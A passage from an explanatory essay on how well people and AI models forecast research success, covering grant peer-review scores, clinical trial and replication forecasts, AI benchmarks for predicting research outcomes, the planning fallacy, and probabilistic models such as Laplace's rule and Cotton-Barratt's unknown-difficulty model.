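The order in which problems are solved could help to separate these explanations. If a new tool makes every problem easier by the same factor, experts will get the dates wrong but the order right, and their rankings will still be useful for choosing what to work on. The order does not seem to have held. The Riemann hypothesis was so daunting that, according to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. Yet it was resolved while many of Bloom's 68 conjectures were probably still open, since 51 of them were open in a count about three weeks earlier. Either those conjectures are harder than their reputation suggests, or the problems that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for people.

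But effort could also explain it. Epoch AI's standard budget was $300 per conjecture, whereas AI companies had good reason to spend heavily on the most famous problem in mathematics. Pessimism also discourages effort, as it did with Ribet and the modularity conjecture, and it seems to affect AI models too. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier. In August, Anthropic's staff member kept Claude working mostly with messages such as "keep going".

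A better test would ask mathematicians for two estimates for each open problem, one for human specialists and one for a named AI model with a fixed budget. Epoch AI's repeated runs show that the AI estimate could be scored within days. The estimate for human specialists may soon be impossible to score if they stop working on the problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because AI can now solve them.

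## Can scientists, or AI models, tell in advance which projects will succeed?

Forecasts about single projects are much easier to check than forecasts about famous open problems, because funders, doctors and conference reviewers judge thousands of projects, while only a handful of famous problems are resolved in a lifetime. A successful project may do little to solve the larger problem, but choosing one requires a similar guess about what will work. In most records of these judgments, people distinguish good projects from bad ones only slightly better than chance, and they expect far too many to succeed.

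### Grant scores

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score proposals and converts the scores to percentiles. A proposal at the 10th percentile ranks among the best 10%. In 2015 two economists published the largest test of these scores, covering more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The economists had adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they could not have got from a CV.

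In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They excluded grants with scores worse than the 20th percentile, because the NIH now seldom funds such proposals. Among the remaining 102,740 grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even among grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

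The two analyses contradict each other less than they seem to. In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, or nearly 100 fewer over ten points, and the typical grant earned only about 128. Grants vary so widely that this gap is almost invisible between any two of them, but an agency that funds thousands would notice it. Reviewers' skill may not explain the whole gap, though. Fang and colleagues point out that newer papers collect more citations than older ones did, and that newer grants tend to have better scores because the NIH has become more selective.

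Only grants scored at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than those below them. Panels may be able to recognise the very best proposals and the weak ones but not to rank those in between, where the NIH's cutoff usually falls. Smaller studies have had mixed results. Fang and colleagues cite two, of about 400 and 1,492 grants, that found no correlation between scores and productivity. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations for 227 projects that another programme had chosen from 2,063 applications.

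### How selection hides skill

These studies all leave out the proposals that never got funding, which makes reviewers look less skilled than they are. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate this effect using a test for choosing trainee pilots. Among all applicants, the correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64. Among the 13% with the best scores, it was only 0.18. The correlation fell because these trainees had similar scores, so luck and other factors accounted for most of the differences in how they did.

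The NIH selects almost as strictly. In 2007 and 2008 it funded 17% of the 39,337 new applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined, and 97% of those funded scored at the 30th percentile or better.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among the selected ones, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the selected divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If scores follow a bell curve and an agency funds the top 20%, u is about 0.47. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.09, which would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. Scores would then explain 3% or 4% of the variation in productivity instead of 1%. Selection therefore makes reviewers look less skilled than they are, but only slightly by this estimate. The estimate could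 be well off, because the formula assumes the same straight-line relationship among rejected proposals, and nobody knows what those would have produced.

Decisions by NIH staff also make the comparison harder to interpret. Staff chose about 15% of the funded applications over others with better scores because they thought these applications stood out. They also negotiated changes to fix weaknesses that reviewers had found. A project with a poor score may therefore have done well because staff chose it carefully or had its weaknesses fixed, much as ARPA-E's directors may have done with low-scoring proposals. Lindner and Nakamura work for the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, so they have a reason to defend the reviews, but their statistical point is sound.

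They argue that a proper test would fund projects at random from across the whole range of scores. Fang and colleagues propose a smaller change, in which reviewers pick the top 20% of proposals and a lottery decides which of those to fund. That would show whether scores predict anything within the top group, but it would provide no evidence about the other 80%.

### Investigators and their own trials

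Grant reviewers don't state probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. In medicine, Jonathan Kimmelman's research group at McGill University has asked scientists for percentages, which can be checked. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts by 740 people in charge of new trials. Each forecast whether their own trial would produce a statistically significant main result in the treatment's favour, recruit enough patients, and finish on time.

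| | Main result positive | Enough patients | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| How often it happened | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score with the calibration error removed | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Chance that a success had a higher forecast than a failure | 76% | 64% | 55% |

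A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25 in every column. Compared with that baseline, the investigators showed no skill at forecasting their results and did far worse at forecasting recruitment and timing. Their forecasts of finishing on time are a clear example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take.

But when one trial succeeded and another failed, the investigator leading the successful one had usually been more confident of success. Subtracting the study's calibration error from the Brier score shows how accurate the forecasts would be if someone corrected for the investigators' optimism. The score for results falls to 0.19, clearly better than the 0.25 from always stating the true success rate of 43%. The corrected score for timing is 0.11, hardly better than the 0.12 from always saying 13%. A funder should therefore lower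 investigators' forecasts of success but keep the trials in the same order, and should estimate completion dates from the record of similar trials instead of using the investigators' dates.

The corrected scores are somewhat too favorable because they use the same outcomes to measure the error and to remove it. Only 17% of the investigators who received the survey answered it, and those who did may have been unusually thoughtful or hopeful.

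Experts seem to do worse at judging which cancer treatments will succeed. Doussau, Kane and colleagues conclude from earlier research, in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, that experts have no ability to do this. One reason could be that investigators know things about their own trials that outsiders don't. Another could be that the 104 trials in the table ranged from early tests of drugs to studies of supplements, devices and changes in behaviour, and some were much more likely to succeed than others. Cancer drugs that reach a large randomised trial have already passed several rounds of testing, so the easy distinctions between them are gone, as they are among the trainee pilots with the best test scores.

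### Forecasting replications

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, the same group (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees in cancer research whether six published mouse experiments would hold up when another laboratory repeated them. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance that it would match the size of the original effect. Five replications had reported results by the time of the study, and none of them found a statistically significant effect or matched the original effect size.

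The experts' Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size. If each experiment had a 75% chance of reaching significance, and the outcomes were independent, five failures in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. So the experts were almost certainly too optimistic, though five experiments are too few to show by how much.

Knowing the topic did not help experts, who scored slightly worse on the experiments closest to their own publications (0.61 for significance, compared with 0.52 on the others, where lower is better), although this difference could be due to chance. More confident people were less accurate. Researchers with more influential publication records did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic.

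Every replication failed, so the test could not show whether forecasters can tell solid findings from weak ones. Someone who predicted failure every time, without reading the experiments, would have had a perfect score. A failed replication can also mean that the second laboratory struggled with the method, and critics considered two of these replications impossible to interpret. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Benjamin and colleagues cite one study in which economists' forecasts of replications correlated with the results, and another in which psychologists' forecasts did not.

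### Machine-learning papers and ideas

Machine-learning researchers are as optimistic about their papers as doctors are about their trials. In 2022 Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported a survey of authors who submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS conference. The median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions. If every author had said 70%, their Brier score would have been 0.39, about twice the 0.19 they would have got by stating the acceptance rate.

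Authors were better at comparing their papers than at predicting acceptance. When they ranked their own submissions by scientific contribution, the ranking conflicted with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Co-authors ranking the same papers disagreed with one another about as often. Even a better judge might not have predicted acceptance much more accurately, because reviewers are inconsistent too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers that year, they agreed on only about three-quarters of the decisions. Acceptance is also a weak measure of success, since a conference can reject a paper that turns out to be important.

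A 2025 experiment by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang came closer to testing whether ideas work. Experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, had previously rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. Si and colleagues randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, erasing the AI's lead.

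Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, so the drop is unlikely to mean that better researchers had picked the human ideas. The first reviewers had apparently been impressed by qualities that did not hold up when the ideas were tested. This shows that their ratings favoured the wrong group of ideas, but not that ratings of individual ideas are worthless. Only one team worked on each idea, so a good idea carried out badly would also look like a bad one.

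### Can AI models pick the better idea?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can make these judgments instead. Health Tech World's *AI can predict study results better than human experts, study finds* (2024) described an early test in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies more accurately than specialists did. But the models only had to tell a real summary of a study from a copy with altered results, and even a small model could learn to choose correctly more than 80% of the time.

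That criticism comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which set a harder task. The researchers took pairs of methods that had been compared in the same paper, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked models which method had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. One pair was two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search the earlier literature. It then picked the better method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each of which included at least one method published after the model's training data ended. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models got about half right.

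Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs. Five people with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority's choice was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained model. Counting only the most accurate person on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human score to 60%.

The comparison is weaker than those percentages suggest. The model got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, and with so few pairs, a gap that large between two equally good judges would not be very surprising. A researcher choosing a project would also think about it for much longer than the experts' nine minutes. However, the experts' poor result does fit with how little they agreed. On average, each person's answer matched the majority of five 75% of the time, compared with 69% if all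 five had guessed at random.

Researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones, so a model tested on published papers could do well by picking the newer method, without understanding either. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not make the model favour them either, though it was somewhat more accurate when the winning idea had the longer description.

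A better safeguard is to use unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues had 35 such ideas, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Other researchers had carried them out, spending an average of 103 hours each. Of the 33 ideas that clearly beat or lost to an existing method, the model predicted 21 correctly, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

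Later work suggests that training matters more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a small open model on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. The model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without such training. Both studies showed each pair to the model twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, but a model that guessed once and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%.

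The small model's success did not carry over fully to other subjects. On leaderboards outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The main test also was not strictly about the future, because the training and test sets covered the same years. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both sets, but the model could still learn which kinds of method were succeeding in that period.

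Predicting how well a system will do is even harder than predicting which system will do better. In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a benchmark and asked them what score a particular AI system had achieved on it. GPT-5, with a tool for searching the literature, was off by an average of 14 points out of 100. None of the other models did meaningfully better than always guessing the overall average. Such tests can easily go wrong. When GPT-5 used its ordinary web search, the source papers for about 70% of the benchmarks were identifiable, so Park and colleagues had to build a search tool that hid them.

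### Forecasting whether and when

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, the broadest test of how well AI models forecast scientific advances. The test is built from 4,760 advances in eight fields between January 2024 and March 2026. Models predict whether an advance will happen by a certain date, which of four methods will make it possible, and when it will appear. The table gives results for advances that came after each model's training data ended.

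| Model | Picked the right method (chance: 25%) | Right about whether it would happen (chance: 50%) | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months late |

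Newer models were much better at picking the method but no better at predicting whether the advance would happen. Answering "no" to every question about whether an advance would happen would have scored 57%, higher than any of the six models. The models were also overconfident in these answers.

Recognising the right method on a list is easier than thinking of it. When Wu and colleagues asked for a solution without offering choices, GPT-5.4 scored 5 out of 10 overall, and only 3.3 for how closely its proposal resembled what the scientists had done. Its proposals were often plausible, but a field usually contains many plausible methods that nobody ends up using.

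Some of the questions about whether an advance would happen describe a real finding in detail, and others describe an altered version that did not come true. One real finding was that certain drugs strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening some side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the question about this finding, reasoning that such a specific result was unlikely to appear by the deadline. It then answered "yes" to a vaguer, altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen the pain relief. A sensible forecaster could make both mistakes. The models also scored close to 50% on advances from before their training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't fully explain their poor results.

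The predicted dates were late partly because Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances each have an even chance of arriving in 2025 or in 2035. A forecaster who said "around 2030" for all ten would be right on average. But only the advances that arrive in 2025, about five of them, would enter the test, and the forecast would look five years too late for each. Llama 3.3 had the smallest error, but this may only be because its guesses happened to fall inside the period the test covers.

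People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison. Wu and colleagues gave both the same background evidence on 100 advances in AI. People were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and picked the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. However, the advances had already happened, and some participants may have vaguely remembered the news, although they were supposed to skip any advances they recognised. GPT-4o was also one of the weaker models at picking methods, so the comparison does not show that people would beat GPT-5.4.

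### Why both results can hold

Wen's model beat experts at choosing between ideas, while the models in CUSP could not tell whether an advance would happen. These results are compatible, mainly because comparing two ideas is easier. If a benchmark is unexpectedly hard, both methods score lower, but the better one still scores higher than the other. A forecaster predicting whether a method will reach a certain score by December also has to know how hard the benchmark is. The forecaster must also guess whether anyone will try the method, whether they will have enough time and money, and when they will publish. Wen's pairs involved none of this guesswork because somebody had already run both methods.

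Training is the other big difference. The models in CUSP had no special training in forecasting research, and Wen's model did no better than chance at choosing between ideas until it was trained on thousands of past results. Nobody has shown whether similar training would help with CUSP's questions. It might help less, because AI papers test many similar methods on shared benchmarks, whereas a discovery in biology or physics may have few close precedents to learn from.

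People were similarly better at comparing projects than at estimating numbers. Investigators could tell to some extent which trials would succeed but badly misjudged how many would, and authors were better at ranking their papers than at predicting acceptance. The experts who judged Wen's pairs were an exception, since they could not reliably compare them.

It is unclear how far today's best AI models have moved beyond these results. The newest model in CUSP's main results is GPT-5.4, and nobody seems to have published scores on any of these tests for the GPT-6 generation. Better scores on the old questions would be hard to interpret, because a newer model's training data may include the answers. Wu and colleagues have therefore started a second set of questions about events that had not happened when they asked. In one, they asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well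 AI can operate a computer, would pass 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

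## Why are some problems predictable and others not?

People and AI models are better at comparing two projects than at predicting when either will succeed, and forecasters have done better on computing than on almost anything else. These differences depend mostly on the problem and how much anyone could have learned about it, and less on the forecaster's talent.

### How long a trend lasts

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright attributes the good record of computing forecasts to a feedback loop that kept the trend going. Cheaper chips made experiments cheaper, so more people could learn the technology and improve it, and their improvements cut costs again. A forecaster can extend a trend like this without knowing which invention will come next.

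It is hard to know in advance which trends will continue. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that anyone who had projected the pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the exception, where the same method would have produced too low a forecast.

A trend can also be close to its end with little sign of it in the data. *Technological Forecasting*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, notes that exponential growth looks like the early part of a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. Suppose a technology starts out doubling every two years. When it reaches 10% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which noisy data could easily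 hide. A forecaster who extends the original trend from there will predict that the technology passes its ceiling in less than seven years.

The essayist Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, argues that a long exponential trend is often a series of S-curves, in which each technology improves quickly and then levels off as another replaces it. Engineers could not have kept shrinking vacuum tubes, but transistors replaced them and computers kept improving. Someone who correctly predicts the limit of one component can therefore be wrong about the overall trend.

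### Practice with feedback

Most research problems have no trend to extend, so forecasters rely on judgment. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about when to trust experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was remarkably good.

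Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases found cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

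A researcher can meet the conditions for one kind of judgment but not another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. They cite a review that lists mathematicians and physicists among the professions with real expertise, but judging whether an argument is sound is a different skill from predicting when somebody will find one. A mathematician tests thousands of arguments and often learns within days whether they work, but may see only a handful of the field's famous problems solved in a lifetime. Success at judging arguments can create unjustified confidence in predicting solutions, and people cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from skill.

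People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. A senior scientist gets the same kind of feedback if they call a problem hopeless, steer students away from it and then see no progress.

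The first condition, a predictable environment, is hard to apply before the results are in. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political events are close to unpredictable largely because experts forecast them no better than newspaper readers did, and they admit that nobody could be sure of this when the study began. If we can recognise an unpredictable environment only by the failure of its experts, the condition is more useful for explaining past forecasting records than for predicting new ones. The second condition is more useful in advance, since anyone can count how many similar forecasts a person has made and seen resolved.

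The conditions also concern quick intuition, but a researcher choosing an agenda has time to look at data. Formulas can use cues that are too weak for people to notice or apply consistently. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than professionals in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But a formula needs many similar cases and a stable environment. Wen and colleagues trained their model on 6,000 pairs of past methods, and most open problems have no comparable data.

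### Every step of a plan, or any one of several plans

People who forecast their own projects usually imagine the plan going well. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for DARPA, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called the resulting underestimates the planning fallacy and named scientists among those most prone to it. Each possible setback is unlikely, but at least one will probably happen when a project has many parts, as DARPA's autonomous vehicle did. Adding extra time rarely solves the problem, because people start from the plan and adjust too little.

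Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third met their own forecast, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". In another experiment, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about their plans, 7% about past experience, and 3% about what might go wrong. The bias disappeared in a later experiment when students had to connect their past experience to the forecast.

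The thesis forecasts still had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Clinical investigators' forecasts of finishing on time were much less informative.

The usual remedy is the outside view, but it needs similar cases. The American Planning Association endorsed a formal version for public works in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use, on a tram line in Edinburgh. Many cities have built tram lines, but Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no base rate. They suggested that projects with little else in common can sometimes be compared by their percentage overrun. A researcher could check how late a field's previous five-year plans ran and extend the new one to match. This would improve the date for a project that succeeds,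 but it would not show whether the project will succeed. Outsiders can also overcorrect, as people did in Buehler and colleagues' last experiment when they overestimated how long others would take.

Experts who dismiss a technology often underestimate the chance that at least one approach to it will work. Gwern points out that a technology needs only one successful plan, even though each plan fails if any of its essential steps fails. Suppose there are six independent ways to solve a problem, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 74%. If an expert proves that the most obvious method is hopeless, that chance falls only to 67%.

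Gwern's examples include protein folding, which is so hard in a formal sense that some people declared it impossible to solve well. But that formal result is about the worst cases, which may be harder than the proteins found in nature. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of their structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could.

Researchers can be too optimistic about their own plans and, at the same time, too pessimistic about their field. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, for example, arrived more than a decade later than its developers had planned, but chipmakers found other ways to keep shrinking their circuits.

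The calculation with six methods holds only if the methods are independent, and often they are not. If all six need the same missing idea, and there is a 20% chance that anyone will find it, the chance of success is at most 20%. Forecasters can also keep imagining more methods until almost any technology looks likely. Gwern accepts that a dismissal is sound if it rules out every method, as one based on a law of thermodynamics might, and fairly strong if all known methods share one very difficult step.

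### Tools from outside the field

Specialists judge how hard a problem is by the methods they know. A tool from another field can make many problems easier at once, and specialists may have no reason to expect it. AlphaFold, for example, used machine-learning methods from outside structural biology. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had thought were decades away from proof.

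When a new tool makes many problems in a field tractable at once, forecasts across the field are wrong in the same direction. A specialist who made 50 forecasts before the tool arrived may get all 50 wrong just because they didn't foresee the tool. Similarly, someone who expected the tool may get 50 forecasts right without knowing much about any of the problems.

A new tool is also a convenient excuse for bad judgment, as the unit distance problem showed.

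Specialists could estimate how hard a problem would be with a tool of a given strength, and people who follow the tool's progress could estimate when it will be that strong. This would keep misjudgments of the problem separate from misjudgments of the tool.

### Reasons to sound hopeful

Forecasters can also benefit from optimism. Buehler and colleagues note that supporters of large public works may deliberately understate how much the projects will cost and how long they will take in order to win approval, and scientists who apply for grants have a similar motive.

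Incentives can't be the whole explanation, though. In one experiment, Buehler and colleagues told some students that their predictions would be compared with what happened, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. Participants were on average 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the time they had predicted, but 37% of the projects met that forecast. None of the students had a grant to win, so the experiment shows that optimism can arise without a financial motive, but it doesn't rule out that money makes a difference. Kahneman and Tversky also observed that people often underestimate time and cost even when they are penalised for it.

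Some people with reason to exaggerate a technology's prospects have underestimated them instead. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the success of wireless telephony surprised some of its inventors and promoters.

Funders can also end up with overly optimistic forecasts even when every applicant is honest. Suppose ten projects each have a 30% chance of success, and the teams' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 45% on average. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore usually overestimate its chance of success, which is still 30%.

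### The mathematics of unknown difficulty

Sometimes a forecaster knows little more than how much effort has already gone into a problem without solving it. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a simple model in which a problem is solved once the total effort reaches some threshold, N. Nobody knows N, even to within a factor of ten.

The model therefore treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. N has the same chance of being between 1 and 10 person-years as between 10 and 100, and so on up to a limit, D. If a is the smallest plausible value, the chance that an effort of x is enough is:

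P(N ≤ x) = ln(x/a) / ln(D/a)

Now suppose people have spent x and failed. Before they started, the chance that N was between x and 2x was ln 2 / ln(D/a), and the chance that N was more than x was ln(D/x) / ln(D/a). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that doubling the total effort will solve the problem:

P(solved by 2x, given failure at x) = ln 2 / ln(D/x)

The smallest plausible value cancels out. The formula holds as long as 2x is no more than D.

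If D is 1,000 times the effort so far, the chance is 0.693/6.908, or about 10%. If D is only ten times the effort so far, it is 0.693/2.303, or about 30%. The chance rises as failures mount up because the model assumes somebody will succeed before the effort reaches D, so each failure narrows the range in which that success can come.

Each doubling also takes twice as much work as the one before. Suppose D is 1,000 person-years. After one person-year of failure, a second has a 10% chance of success. After 100 person-years of failure, another 100 have a 30% chance, or about 0.3% per person-year.

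The upper limit, D, has little effect on the answer. Raising D from 1,000 times the effort so far to a million times lowers the chance only from 10% to 5%. In a follow-up on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt applies the model to nuclear fusion, using rough guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time people have put in 100 times as many resources. These imply that each extra dollar yields about $22 in benefits. Raising the upper limit 1,000-fold would cut this to about $9, while lowering the chance of eventual success from 50% to 5% would cut it to about $2.

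The model also shows how much a new tool could matter. If a tool multiplies the total effective effort by m, the chance of solving a problem is ln m / ln(D/x), where x is the effort so far. Among 60 problems for which D is 1,000 times x, doubling the total effort should solve about six, and a tool that raises it tenfold should solve about 20.

### When there may be no solution

The results change much more if the problem may be impossible. Let q be the chance, before anyone starts, that a solution exists within the limit D. The chance that doubling the effort succeeds is then:

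P = q ln 2 / [q ln(D/x) + (1 − q) ln(D/a)]

The smallest plausible effort, a, no longer cancels out, because failure is now evidence that there is no solution, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely an early success was. The next table assumes that a solution, if there is one, takes between 1 and 10,000 person-years.

| Chance at the start that a solution exists | Next doubling succeeds after 10 failed person-years | Next doubling succeeds after 1,000 failed person-years |
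|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 6% |

In the last row, the chance that a solution exists drops from 50% to 20% after 1,000 person-years of work. When a problem remains unsolved after a lot of work, doubts about whether it has a solution can matter more than any estimate of how hard it is.

Cotton-Barratt calls the models "quite crude" and offers them as a starting point. They fail when part of the work has a known length. A new vaccine, for example, needs years of trials even if someone has the right idea tomorrow. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the claim that progress is proportional to the logarithm of spending is an extra assumption, which holds only if a problem's tractability stays the same as spending grows.

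### Laplace's rule

An older approach, due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, counts attempts instead of effort. It assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that at the start all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This gives 10% after eight failures and 1% after 98.

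*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) first applied the rule to human-level AI by counting each of the 64 years since the field began in 1956 as a failure. This gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

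Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, based on loose comparisons with other ambitious research, and the estimate for 2036 fell from 20% to 4%. Counting growth in the computing power used for AI, instead of years, raised the estimate to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. This estimate included an initial 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* objects that a "first trial" is not clear-cut enough to have a sensible probability.

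Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, fix the problem of how to divide up time. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten if the decade counts as a single trial, and 48% if each year counts separately. Their corrected rule gives the chance of at least one success in the next t years, after T years without any, as:

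P = 1 − 1/(1 + t/T)

The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule always gives an unsolved problem a 50% chance of being solved by the time the wait so far has doubled. Sevilla and Erdil warn that this is too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there is for most famous research problems.

The next table applies these methods to a problem that people have worked on for 64 years without success. It shows the chance that they will solve it in the next 64 years if they put in the same effort each year.

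| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, with one trial a year | 50% |
| The same, but with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 | 15% |
| Effort needed could be up to 10 times the effort so far | 30% |
| Effort needed could be up to 1,000 times the effort so far | 10% |
| As in the previous row, but with even odds at the start that no solution exists, and a minimum effort of a tenth of that so far | 4% |

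The history is the same in every row, so the range from 4% to 50% comes entirely from the assumptions. A forecaster who quotes one of these figures should say which assumption produced it.

None of the methods accounts for partial progress. After the failed desert race of 2004, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of a finisher in 2005 at one in three, whether the best vehicle had stopped after 7 miles or 140. Davidson acknowledges that the framework leaves out how close researchers are to a solution and how fast they are moving, which some people would consider the most important evidence. The framework's estimates make sense only as a starting point, to be adjusted when better evidence is available.

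| | More trustworthy forecast | Less trustworthy forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | A long trend, with the same forces still behind it | No measure of progress, or a trend near its limit |
| Feedback | The forecaster has seen many similar forecasts resolve | The forecaster sees a few ambiguous outcomes in a career |
| Similar cases | Records of many comparable projects, including failures | No close precedent, or records of successes only |
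| Methods | Several independent methods could work, or a proof rules out all of them | Success depends on one long plan, or the dismissal covers only one method |
| Tools | Researchers will probably use much the same tools | A tool from another field is improving fast |
| Existence | A solution certainly exists | The problem may be impossible |
| Incentives | The forecaster gains nothing from sounding hopeful | The forecaster needs funding, or the funder chose the highest estimate |

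## How have alignment researchers' own bets turned out so far?

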